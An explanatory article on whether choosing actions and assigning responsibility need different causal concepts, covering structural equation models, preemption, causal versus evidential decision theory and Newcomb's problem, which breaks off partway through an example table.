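# Whether choosing actions and assigning responsibility need different causal concepts

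## Two uses of a causal model: choosing an act and judging one

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system depend on one another. The technique goes back to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since contributed to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). People use such models for two different purposes. An engineer deciding whether to open a sluice gate wants to know how opening it would affect the water level downstream. An inquiry after a flood tries to establish whether opening the gate flooded the village.

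Philosophers, statisticians, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether one causal concept can serve both for choosing actions and for assigning responsibility. People would rarely notice the disagreement, because when an act brings about an outcome, the outcome usually would not have happened without it. But an act can also bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway, as a short murder story shows.

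### Assassin and Backup

The story comes from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009). Assassin puts a lethal poison in a victim's drink. Backup stands by and would have added a lethal poison if Assassin had not. The victim drinks and dies.

A structural equation model of the story is a set of variables together with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Three variables will do. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the drink and 0 if not, let B be the same for Backup, and let D be 1 if the victim dies. Then:

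- A = 1
- B = 1 − A
- D = A or B

The "or" means that D is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. Assassin's decision presumably has causes, but the model leaves them out and takes the value of A as given, so A is called exogenous. B and D are endogenous because the model's equations fix their values.

In these equations, the variable on the left depends on whatever is on the right, so they can't be freely rearranged like the equations of school algebra. B = 1 − A and A = 1 − B are arithmetically equivalent, but only the first fits the story, in which Backup waits on Assassin and not the other way around.

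The causal content lies mostly in the rule for changing the equations. An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside the model. To work out what would follow, one replaces the equation for that variable with the new value and leaves all the other equations alone. If a third party forces Backup to poison the drink whatever Assassin does, B = 1 replaces B = 1 − A, and A stays at 1 because Assassin's act does not causally depend on Backup's. Somebody who merely finds out that Backup poisoned the drink, and who knows the arrangement between the killers, can infer that Assassin did not, but one cannot infer this when an intervention has set B.

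The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that starts outside the system and need not involve human action. The usual real-life approximation is a randomised drug trial, in which a coin flip determines who takes the drug, replacing the usual influences such as education or health insurance.

One can use interventions to compute what would have happened if things had gone differently. An outcome counterfactually depends on an event if it would not have happened without the event. One can test whether the death depends on Assassin's poisoning by setting A to 0 and solving the remaining equations.

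| Change to the model | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and B to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Assassin does not use the poison, Backup steps in and D is still 1. The victim dies under both settings of A, so the death does not counterfactually depend on what Assassin did. The victim would survive only if neither killer acted.

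Yet Assassin killed the victim, and Backup never touched the drink. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which one event causes an outcome and so prevents a backup that would otherwise have caused it. It is an old problem for the common law's "but-for" test, which defines a cause as something without which the harm would not have occurred. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021), a survey of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, traces recognition of this failure back to at least 1925. The paper's own example has the same three equations as above, with two children and a window in place of two killers and a victim.

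Almost everyone agrees about such cases, but Beckers and Vennekens hold that the preempting act is not a cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) notes. On their view, Assassin's poisoning did not cause the death, so there is no mismatch to explain in this story.

Hitchcock and Knobe use six variables rather than the three above, adding whether each killer set off on the mission and whether the drink contains poison. In their model too, the victim still dies if Assassin's poisoning is removed. What makes such equations correct is disputed. Hitchcock suggests that they are correct when the counterfactuals they imply are true. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, doubts that there are "right" models at all and would settle for useful ones. The method also assumes modularity, meaning that one equation can be disrupted while the others still hold.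 The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has criticised this assumption, but it seems harmless in the poisoning case, since somebody could hold back Assassin's hand without altering Backup's instructions.

### Influence and actual causation

Now suppose that two people study these equations, one before the poisoning and one after it.

Before acting, an agent has to choose among several possible acts, and the obvious way to use a causal model is to treat each act as an intervention and see what follows. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, also work in reverse, showing that if a person's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, one can recover from them the causal judgments the person relies on. Suppose Assassin wavers at the last moment and asks whether holding back would save the victim. It would not, because the victim's survival is not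 within Assassin's power, but Assassin may have other reasons to hold back, such as not wanting to be a killer.

The person who uses the equations after the event wants to know whom to hold responsible. "Responsible" can mean having a duty, as a lifeguard has a duty to keep swimmers alive even on days when nobody drowns. Here it means backward-looking responsibility, which is responsibility for an outcome that has occurred, as when a swimmer drowns and people ask whether the lifeguard is to blame. Bringing about the outcome is at most one ingredient of this responsibility, since people also ask about intention, knowledge and excuses. Backup is hardly innocent, having stood ready to commit murder, but did not kill the victim.

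One variable influences another when the value of the second depends on how the first is set. Assassin's act (A) does not influence whether the victim dies (D), because D is 1 whatever the value of A. An agent controls what the agent influences, so Assassin does not control whether the victim dies. Actual causation is a relation between particular events that occurred, as when this poisoning brought about this death. Baumgartner and Glynn (2013), in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, contrast an actual cause with a merely potential one, such as a preempted backup, which could have produced the effect but did not.

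A appears in the equations for both D and B, so there are two routes from Assassin's act to the death, one direct and one through Backup. Some writers would say that A influences D along each route and that the two influences cancel. Below, "influence" without qualification means the net effect, which is what matters for control.

A second version of the story shows how the two concepts differ. In it, Assassin loses heart, A is 0, and Backup poisons the drink. D still responds to A in the same way, since the victim dies whether or not Assassin acts, but now Backup is the killer. Someone could therefore know exactly how the death would respond to Assassin's act and still not know who committed the murder. They would also need to know which acts took place and have a rule for picking out the actual causes among them. Philosophers have put a lot of work into finding such a rule.

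Hitchcock lists some features that help identify actual causation, though he says they do not define it. Actual causation relates particular events rather than types of event, and it depends on what actually happened. People usually assert it afterwards, and it matters especially for judgments of moral responsibility and legal liability.

The difference is easy to miss in English, although J. Dmitri Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* points out that speakers do mark it to some extent. "Cause" usually joins happenings, as in "the battle caused the cotillion to end", while "affect" and "influence" usually join clauses that begin with "whether", "how" or "when", as in "whether we catch the bus influences when we arrive". But few people notice this, and "cause" sounds general. Hitchcock complains in an interview with Richard Marshall that a listener can't tell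 from a sentence like "Suzy's throwing her rock caused the bottle to smash" that it involves one specialised causal concept rather than causation as such. Philosophers were slow to notice too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, those who analysed causation using counterfactuals focused entirely on statements of the form "event c caused event e" from the 1970s until causal models arrived at the start of this century.

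The technical terms do little to clarify the distinction. Writers call actual causation "singular", "token" or "event" causation, and some use plain "causation" for what Gallow calls influence. "Token" is particularly misleading because philosophers use it for a single instance as opposed to a general type, and influence can also be particular. For example, how much one person waters one plant influences how tall that plant grows. "Actual causation" became the standard philosophical term with Pearl's work in 2000, though it had been used for much longer in the literature on tort, the law of civil wrongs.

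### Four answers

Does a person who chooses need the same causal concept as a person who assigns responsibility? There are four main answers.

One view is that a single concept serves both uses. Philosophers perhaps assume this more often than they defend it at length. The assumption appears in discussions of causal decision theory, the view that agents should rank acts by what would result from them, holding fixed whatever the acts do not influence. *Overdetermination in Causal Decision Theory*, for example, begins from the thought that cases with more than one sufficient cause are a problem for the general notion of causation, and so might be a problem for a theory of choice that relies on that notion. This worry arises only if the theory of choice does rely on it. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, describes a related view, on which the theory of decision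 is built on a prior theory of causation. A philosopher could also reach the one-concept view by denying that influence is a separate relation, and treating claims about how watering affects growth as generalisations about particular episodes in which watering caused growth. Siding with Beckers and Vennekens about preemption would bring "cause" closer to plain dependence, but would not by itself commit anyone to a single concept.

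Hitchcock and Gallow think that choice and responsibility need different causal concepts, with influence serving choice and actual causation serving responsibility. Hitchcock argued for this in his 2013 article "What is the 'Cause' in Causal Decision Theory?". As Baumgartner and Glynn summarise it, actual causation is a retrospective notion, used to assign causal responsibility after the event, while causal decision theory uses a prospective notion, which involves reasoning from causes to their effects. Gallow's slogan is: "you're responsible for your effects, you have control over what you affect." Some founders of causal decision theory sometimes wrote as though it concerned actual causation. David Lewis spoke of acts that tend to cause good results, and Brian Skyrms of "causal consequences". Gallow regards these as understandable slips, since nobody had yet carefully separated the two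 relations. Hitchcock and Knobe agree that deliberation can do without actual causation, but they hold that judgments about actual causes are still valuable because they help people find good places to intervene.

Others think two concepts are too few. In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Enno Fischer distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing actual causation. He argues that the three together explain people's intuitions about some difficult thought experiments better than any unified account does, and that agents who need causal concepts to guide their actions are better off with all three. These are all concepts of actual causation, so anyone who accepts them and also keeps influence has at least four causal concepts. Hitchcock has some sympathy with this sort of plurality. In the interview with Marshall, he describes a stereo whose power button can only cut off the sound,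 while its bass and treble knobs can shape the sound but not silence it. He thinks that once we know how the sound depends on each control, there is no further question about which of them really causes it.

Some philosophers think that choosing needs no causal concept at all. According to evidential decision theory, agents should rank acts by how good the news of performing them would be. What matters is what an act is evidence for, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss does not affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* names several defenders. Richard Jeffrey left causal relations out of his principles of choice for the sake of economy. Ellery Eells argued that evidential principles, properly applied,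 give the same recommendations as causal decision theory, so the causal apparatus is unnecessary. Arif Ahmed defends the evidential theory and raises objections to the causal one. Evidential decision theorists need not agree with Bertrand Russell, who in 1912 denied that there are causal relations of any kind. They can accept that people use causal concepts to assign responsibility while denying that agents need them to choose.

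The Assassin and Backup case cannot be used to decide between evidential and causal decision theory. An Assassin who knows the equations is certain that the victim will die whether or not Assassin administers the poison, so both acts are equally bad news about the victim. The two theories can conflict only when an act is evidence of something it does not influence.

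## A window that will break anyway: what a chooser needs to know

Suzy wants a window broken and does not care how. Billy has just thrown a stone that will break it if she does nothing. She is deciding whether to throw a stone of her own, which would knock his aside and then break the window. Throwing would take some effort and gain her nothing.

The philosopher Brian Hedden used this case in a 2023 article, with "you" and "I" as the two throwers, and Gallow discusses it at length. It has the same structure as the poisoning, with Suzy in Assassin's place. Gallow points out that a real Suzy might be able to save the window by throwing at a certain angle, so the example limits her to throwing or not throwing. The window breaks either way, so she has no control over whether it breaks. But if she throws, she will be the one who broke it and will have a duty to repair it.

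It seems clear that she has no reason to throw. It is less clear which causal facts she relies on in working this out.

### The formula

Causal decision theorists have a formula for such cases. Robert Stalnaker proposed it in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it and made it public in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The expected utility of an act A is

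U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. V(O) is how much the agent values an outcome. The box and arrow abbreviate a counterfactual, "if A were done, O would result", and P is the agent's degree of belief in that counterfactual, between 0 and 1. The agent should choose an act for which U is highest.

Suppose that a broken window is worth 10 to Suzy and an intact one 0, and that the effort of throwing costs her 1. An outcome has to include everything she cares about, so a broken window together with a tired arm is worth 9. If she is certain about how the stones would fly, then:

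- U(throw) = 1 × 9 = 9
- U(not throw) = 1 × 10 = 10

So she should not throw. The 10 for not throwing comes entirely from Billy's stone, and it counts in full because the window would still break if she didn't throw.

She might have doubts about Billy's aim. Let q be the probability that his stone would break the window if she left it alone, and suppose that her own throw is sure to work. Not throwing is then worth 10q and throwing is still worth 9, so she should throw only if q is below 0.9. All she needs to know is how likely the window is to end up broken under each option. (A plan with several steps can call for more causal information than this.)

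Causal decision theory also has a popular slogan, which is that one should do whatever is likely to cause good results. Somebody who took the slogan literally would use a different probability:

U*(A) = Σ P(A causes O) × V(O)

If Suzy throws, her throw will cause the window to break, so throwing gets 1 × 9 = 9. If she doesn't, Billy's stone will break the window and she will have caused nothing, so not throwing gets 0. By this formula she should throw. That is bad advice, because she would give up 1 for a result she would get anyway.

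The second formula is wrong to give not throwing a 0. Suzy is sure to get a broken window, which is worth 10 to her, but the formula leaves it out because she would not have caused it. One could argue that not throwing is also a cause, because it lets Billy's stone through. Not throwing would then get 10, and the ranking would be right again. But Suzy would have to settle the long-running philosophical dispute over whether omissions can be causes before she could decide whether to throw.

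### Hitchcock's argument from the missing counterexamples

Simple counterfactual definitions of causal notions usually fail in cases of preemption. The best-known example is the but-for definition of a cause, which fails for Assassin and Backup. According to Baumgartner and Glynn's summary of his 2013 article, Hitchcock describes how simple counterfactual theories of memory, free will and dispositions have failed in the same way.

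Suppose that a man decides on his own to commit a crime, while a neurosurgeon stands by who would have forced the decision on him if he had wavered. The man could not have done otherwise, but he seems responsible because the surgeon never had to step in. This case counts against the view that people act freely only if they could have done otherwise. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even though it would not break if struck, because a sorcerer is waiting to toughen it the instant anything touches it. And a woman can remember a party even if, had she missed it, a friend would have described it so vividly that she would now have the same impression of it.

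Hitchcock argues that preemption never makes causal decision theory's advice wrong, even though the theory also uses simple counterfactuals, which do not capture actual causation. He concludes that the "cause" in causal decision theory is a different relation, one that simple counterfactuals do capture.

An argument from missing counterexamples is only as good as the search for them, but here we can also explain why they are missing. With the neurosurgeon present, the crime no longer depends on the man's choice, but he is still responsible for it. Billy's stone makes the breaking independent of Suzy's throw, and this also removes her reason to throw. A theory of choice ought to count an act as pointless when a backup makes it so.

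Lewis published a famous theory of causation in 1973 and a version of causal decision theory in 1981. Hitchcock observes in the interview with Marshall that the decision theory never uses the theory of causation. It uses a relation Lewis called causal dependence instead. One event causally depends on another, distinct event if it would have a higher chance of happening with the other than without it. Gallow considers this relation very nearly the same as influence.

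In a 2017 talk at UC Irvine, *What does Philosophy Need from a Theory of Causation?*, Hitchcock broadened the complaint. Philosophers often justify analysing causation by listing other concepts that involve it, such as responsibility, rational choice, knowledge and perception. Hitchcock argued that their analyses do little to clarify those concepts, partly because the analyses concentrate on actual causation.

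### Early, late and simultaneous stones

In *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, Céspedes compares three theories of choice on variants of the stone-throwing story. The evidential theory uses the probability of an outcome given the act. The causal theory uses the Stalnaker and Gibbard–Harper formula. The third, which Céspedes calls intuitive causal decision theory, uses the probability that the act causes the outcome, taking "causes" in its ordinary sense without analysing it.

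In all the variants, Suzy wants a bottle broken, and throwing a stone at it has no downside for her. In the symmetric case, her stone and Billy's would hit the bottle at the same time, and either would be enough to break it. In early preemption, Billy is ready to throw but will do so only if Suzy signals that she won't. In late preemption, Billy throws regardless, but if Suzy also throws, her stone will get there first and his will fly through the place where the bottle had been.

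| Theory | Symmetric | Early preemption | Late preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Causal | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Intuitive causal | Throw | Indifferent | Throw, unless omissions can be causes |

The evidential and causal theories agree throughout because the bottle is almost certain to break whatever Suzy does. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

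Under the intuitive theory, whether Suzy should throw or can be indifferent depends on how the bottle would be broken. In the early case, she either throws or sends a signal that causes Billy's throw, which causes the bottle to break. If the causes of a cause are also causes of its effect, Suzy causes the breaking either way and can be indifferent. In the late case, she sends no signal. Her holding back may still cause the breaking by letting Billy's stone reach the bottle, and then she can again be indifferent. But if omissions cannot be causes, she should throw. In the symmetric case, Billy's stone will hit the bottle whether or not she throws, so Céspedes thinks people would not call her holding back a cause, and she should throw.

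These differences should not matter to someone who only wants a broken bottle. Céspedes agrees that throwing seems the wrong advice in the late case. The window case resembles the late case because Suzy sends Billy no signal and the verdict depends on whether letting his stone through counts as causing the breaking.

Omissions also complicate everyday choices. Céspedes considers whether to water a plant. If failing to water it would cause its death, the intuitive theory gives a strong reason to water it. Some philosophers think that omissions cause nothing, and would say that the dry soil kills the plant. On their view, the death no longer counts against the omission, so the reason to water is weaker. The counterfactual formula avoids this debate, because everyone agrees that the plant would die without water.

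In another of Céspedes's examples, following the intuitive theory is worse than wasting a throw. Suzy is on a bad run and has, say, a 0.3 chance of hitting the bottle. Billy is on a good run and has a 0.9 chance, but he will throw only if she doesn't. If she only wants the bottle broken, she should let him throw. But her throw has a 0.3 chance of causing the breaking, and her holding back has a lower chance of causing it if people are reluctant to call an omission a cause. On the intuitive theory, she should then throw, which cuts the bottle's chance of breaking from 0.9 to 0.3.

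Céspedes does not think the intuitive theory is simply irrational, and offers two reasons why someone might throw in the symmetric case. One is insurance, because if either stone misses, the other will still break the bottle. This is a good reason, but the counterfactual formula already includes it. Suppose a broken bottle is worth 10, throwing costs 1, and each stone independently has a 0.8 chance of hitting. If both Suzy and Billy throw, the bottle breaks with probability 0.96, so throwing is worth 9.6 − 1 = 8.6 to Suzy, against 8 for leaving it to Billy, and she should throw. If each stone has a 0.95 chance, throwing is worth 8.975 and not throwing 9.5, so she should not throw. The value of insurance depends on how much the extra stone raises the probability of a broken bottle, and Suzy can work this out without asking which stone would be the cause.

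The other reason is self-confidence. If Suzy and Billy are equally good at smashing bottles, she has no reason to trust his throw over her own. Céspedes presents this as a way of breaking ties, and it is harmless in that role. But it no longer applies once throwing has a downside, and Céspedes accepts that Suzy should not throw if it would waste energy.

Céspedes also doubts whether Hitchcock's contrast between retrospective and prospective causation explains much. Anyone deliberating has to assume that the acts they are considering have not happened yet, so calling the chooser's concept prospective adds little. This objection has some force, because tense is not essential to the difference between the concepts. Before anyone throws, a spectator can ask which stone will break the window, which is a question about actual causation in the future. Afterwards, Suzy can ask whether throwing made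 any difference, which is a question about influence in the past. The contrast in tense describes when people usually need each concept, and Hitchcock's main argument does not depend on it.

Céspedes also tries keeping the word "cause" in the formula but defining it by counterfactual dependence, so that an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. This gives the right advice about the bottle, that Suzy should be indifferent between throwing and holding back, but for a strange reason. Neither act would count as a cause, so both get an expected utility of about zero, even though the bottle she wants broken is certain to break.

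### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

The Stalnaker and Gibbard–Harper formula has a weakness unrelated to preemption. It assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. Gallow illustrates the problem with a bet on a coin toss in which the agent loses $99 on heads and $100 on tails. If the agent declines and nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. In that case, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue. An agent who knows this gives both a probability of zero, so the bet's expected utility is also zero, which makes it look no worse than declining.

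Lewis's version of the theory avoids the problem by using dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis spells out, in full detail, how the agent's present choice would or would not affect whatever matters to the agent. The agent considers how good each act would be if a given hypothesis K were true, and weights the answers by the probability of each hypothesis:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Suzy needs to consider only two hypotheses, that the window would break whether or not she threw and that it would break only if she threw. If she gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05, throwing is worth 9 under both, and not throwing is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, as in the earlier formula with q at 0.95. A dependency hypothesis can also describe chances. In the coin case, it would assign the bet an even chance of losing $99 or $100, which makes taking the bet about as bad as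 it looks.

Brian Skyrms's version replaces Lewis's hypotheses with the factors outside the agent's influence, such as Billy's aim. Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow for cases in which even the chances are indeterminate. Joyce asks what the chance would be that a child one never has would grow up to be a dentist, and thinks there is no answer. Gallow proves that all these versions agree under certain assumptions, which the window case satisfies.

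### Is the theory causal or counterfactual?

Everyone in this debate agrees Suzy should not throw, but Hedden thinks her case counts against causal decision theory. In the abstract of a talk titled *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2022), he defends evaluating an act by the outcomes that would be likely if one performed it. Philosophers have treated this view as a version of causal decision theory, but Hedden thinks it is a different and better theory.

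According to Gallow, Hedden acknowledges that every existing version of causal decision theory gives the right advice about the window. But Hedden objects that they can do so only by abandoning their guiding idea, that one should evaluate acts by how likely they are to cause good results. Suzy's throw would cause a good result, yet she should not throw. He therefore proposes renaming the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the case does show that the slogan about causing good results is not completely accurate.

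Gallow replies that there are two possible guiding thoughts, both causal. The first is to consider an act's effects, meaning the events it would actually cause. The second is to consider how the act affects the world and ignore whatever one cannot influence. Only the first gives Suzy a reason to throw. Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision theory mostly had the second in mind, and that the "causal" in its name refers to influence.

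Counterfactuals are enough to describe influence, but Gallow still calls influence causal because only some counterfactuals will do. Suppose that Suzy never throws unless she sees that Billy's stone is going wide. Someone who knows this might say, "If she had thrown, Billy's stone would have been going wide." This sounds true, but it reasons backwards from the throw to what must have led to it. Suzy should not use it to decide whether to throw, because her throw would not change the course of Billy's stone before her own stone reached it. She needs what Gallow calls causal counterfactuals, which hold fixed everything except her choice and whatever it influences.

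A defender of Hedden could reply that one can pick out the right counterfactuals without mentioning causes. Lewis tried to do this by imagining that the past stays as it was until a small miracle makes the agent act differently. Baumgartner and Glynn report that philosophers still disagree about whether this works better than defining the counterfactuals by interventions, which are themselves causal. Even if Lewis succeeded, he would only have explained influence in terms of something else. Lewis thought he had done this and still called his theory causal. Gallow adds that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce had a practical reason for the name, since they hoped that people who analysed influence in terms of counterfactuals, chances or probabilities could all accept the same theory of choice.

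Gallow seems right about the name and Hedden about the slogan, and their remaining disagreement is small. When there is no fact about which outcome would result, Hedden would follow Sobel and Joyce rather than Lewis and Skyrms. He also raises an objection involving a choice between two bets on whether the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe entail that one takes the first bet. Gallow argues that the answer depends on how one reads counterfactuals about a deterministic past, a question that arises on either theory.

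Hedden raises another objection, about acts that people value for themselves. A man can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home. He would like to walk, and he would like dessert to be cake rather than jello, but the cook has already made it. Hedden suggests that causal decision theorists must ignore the value of the walk, because walking does not cause itself. Gallow answers that in Lewis's theory an outcome combines an act with a state of the world, so its value includes that of the act. Suppose that walking is worth 4 if dessert is cake and 2 if it is jello, while sitting at home is worth 2 with cake and 0 with jello. If cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth 3 and sitting at home 1, so he should walk.

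### Wanting to be the one who broke it

The same approach helps with a more serious objection, which is that choosers need the concept of actual causation when they want to bring about an outcome themselves. Suppose that Suzy wants to be the one who breaks the window, perhaps because Billy has been telling everyone that she couldn't. She now has a good reason to throw even though the window would break anyway, because she wants her throw to be the actual cause of the breaking.

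Suzy needs to know who would break the window because she cares about being the one who breaks it. The window will break whether or not she throws, but her choice influences who breaks it. Suppose breaking it herself is worth an extra 5 to her. If she throws, she gets 10 for the broken window and 5 for breaking it, minus 1 for a tired arm, which totals 14. If she doesn't throw, Billy breaks it and she gets 10. The original formula therefore favours throwing.

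People can care about actual causation in other ways. Suzy might dread the blame and the repair bill, so that causing the break herself lowers the outcome's value by 5. Or she might be fond of Billy and want him to have the satisfaction of breaking the window, so that a window broken by him is worth 15. The next table compares the original formula with the one that uses P(A causes O), again assuming that an omission is not a cause.

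| What Suzy cares about, besides her arm | Original formula: throw / not throw | "Causes" formula: throw / not throw |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the window breaks | 9 / 10 | 9 / 0 |
| Also being the one who broke it | 14 / 10 | 14 / 0 |
| Also not being the one who broke it | 4 / 10 | 4 / 0 |
| Also that Billy should be the one | 9 / 15 | 9 / 0 |

Under the "causes" formula, she should throw in every row, including the two where she would rather not be the one who broke the window. The formula happens to be right in the second row, where she wants to be the cause. Putting actual causation into the rule amounts to assuming that every chooser wants to be the cause. If we instead include actual causation in V, the value of the outcome, each chooser can give it whatever weight they like, or none. Assassin's reluctance to be a killer would also count as part of V.

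Letting outcomes include details such as who broke the window could make the theory too easy to defend, because a philosopher could justify any foolish choice by inventing a detail that the chooser supposedly cared about. How finely to distinguish outcomes is a problem in decision theory. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez raises it as one of three questions and argues that no answers to them let the theory do everything people want from it, including explaining people's decisions. The problem doesn't arise in the window case because we stipulate that Suzy doesn't care how the window breaks. In real life, we would need evidence of what she cared about, such as whether she would pay to have her stone get there first.

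If Suzy does want to be the one who broke the window, she needs some view about what actual causation is. If she agrees with Beckers and Vennekens that a preempting act is not a cause, she might decide that throwing would not get her what she wants. If her stone and Billy's were going to hit the window together, she would have to decide whether breaking it jointly would count as her having broken it.

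## Newcomb's problem: whether choosing needs a causal concept at all

Evidential and causal decision theory both advise Suzy to leave the window to Billy. They give opposite advice in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

Suppose Suzy faces two boxes. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted her choice. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the prediction was that she would take that box alone. The predictor has since left. Suzy knows all this and cares only about money.

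The evidential theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

- V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So she should take one box. With these prizes, the same reasoning favors one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

In the causal formula, the probability p that the closed box is full is the same for both acts, because her choice does not influence what is in it:

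- U(one box) = 1,000,000p
- U(two boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever p is.

### Holding the prediction fixed

Suppose Suzy takes both boxes and goes home with $1,000. She might say, "If I had taken one box, I would be a millionaire", because the predictor would have foreseen that choice. Billy might answer that if she had taken one box she would have nothing, because the closed box was empty. Both remarks sound reasonable. Suzy is reasoning backwards in time, as in the earlier remark about Billy's stone going wide, and philosophers call this kind of remark a backtracking counterfactual.

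If we put her reading into the causal formula, "if I took one box, I would get a million" has a probability of 0.99, and the formula gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, the same values as the evidential formula. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's theory, on a plausible interpretation, agrees with the evidential theory. A theory that uses counterfactuals therefore does not necessarily recommend taking both boxes.

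Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, explains what else the argument needs. On Lewis's non-backtracking reading, the closest possibility in which Suzy chooses differently shares the actual past until about the moment of choice. The contents of the box would therefore be the same whichever option she took, so both counterfactuals about the million have probability p, the probability that the box is full.

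A structural equation model gives the same result. Suzy's state of mind yesterday determines both the forecast and her choice, and the forecast determines what is in the closed box. Someone who observes her choice can therefore infer her state of mind, and from that what is in the box. An intervention on her choice does not change her state of mind, the forecast or what is in the box. Hitchcock (2016) takes up a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that causal decision theory should use interventions in this way.

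This reading keeps fixed only the parts of the past that the choice does not influence, which is why Gallow calls such counterfactuals causal. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) traces a variant of the puzzle to Nozick's original paper. In that variant, the choice influences the earlier contents of the box, so causal decision theorists take one box too. Skyrms and the interventionists stipulate this reading, since ordinary English sentences with "if" do not always follow it.

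Stalnaker already gave the reason for the stipulation in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972 and published in 1980. Taking one box would give Suzy better evidence that the million is there without changing whether it is, and "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason. Stalnaker adds that after taking both boxes, she should bet that the closed box is empty. She has no reason to regret her choice, since a different one would have changed only the fair odds.

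### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

One-boxers reply that they usually leave with $1 million and two-boxers usually don't. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the causal answer by comparing the two groups with airline passengers. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich. One-boxers had a full box in front of them before they chose, and they would have got another $1,000 by taking both.

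The textbook also describes a version in which a friend has seen inside the closed box and can signal which option would pay better. The friend would signal "both" whether the box were full or empty, so Suzy knows the advice without seeing the signal. The evidential theory implies that she should ignore advice she knows a better-informed friend would give her, which is awkward for the theory.

The theory can even recommend paying to stay ignorant. Suppose the predictor will reveal what is in the closed box unless Suzy pays $100,000. Once she has seen inside, she will take both boxes, so refusing to pay is a sign that the predictor left the closed box empty. Refusing is worth 11,000 by the evidential formula, and paying is worth 890,000.

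Neither side has persuaded the other, and Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". The causal side can consistently explain why one-boxers do well, but that explanation convinces only those who already think a choice should be judged by what it influences.

### Choosing by conditional probabilities alone

If the evidential theory is right, an agent can choose using only conditional probabilities, whose definition does not mention causes. P(O | A) is the probability of O and A together divided by the probability of A. Perhaps only assigning responsibility then needs a causal concept, since the probability of death given each act does not settle whether Assassin or Backup was the killer.

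According to the textbook, another attraction of the evidential theory is that it evaluates an act like any other piece of news, by averaging over the ways it might be true. Causal decision theorists have to say that rational agents sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts.

The usual objection to the evidential formula is that people who followed it would have to avoid harmless acts that are merely signs of trouble. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In the textbook's example, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking −2, so one should abstain, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer.

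Evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, a would-be smoker can feel that urge before choosing. Suppose that people with the urge have a 0.8 chance of cancer whether or not they smoke. Smoking is still worth −7, but abstaining is now worth −8, so the evidential theory also recommends smoking. Price reports that Lewis accepted this defence for fully rational agents who know their own minds, but thought that decision theory should cover other people as well.

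Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, sees the defence as causal reasoning, because in effect it conditions on variables that influence both the act and the outcome. An evidential theorist can reply that the smoker takes the urge into account simply because she knows about it, which seems a good reply whenever she does know. Vassend also considers everyday cases in which the best act will not influence the desired outcome. The evidential theory might still rank the acts correctly in these cases, given suitable probabilities, but he argues that it cannot reproduce the reasoning that leads people to the right act. He also thinks that if both sides may obtain their probabilities by any reasoning they like, the two theories no longer differ.

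Evidential theorists have counterexamples of their own. In one by Arif Ahmed, which Kment discusses, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything. The agent can bet on the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that the agent's arm will stay down. The agent places the bet by raising the arm or keeping it down:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
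|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

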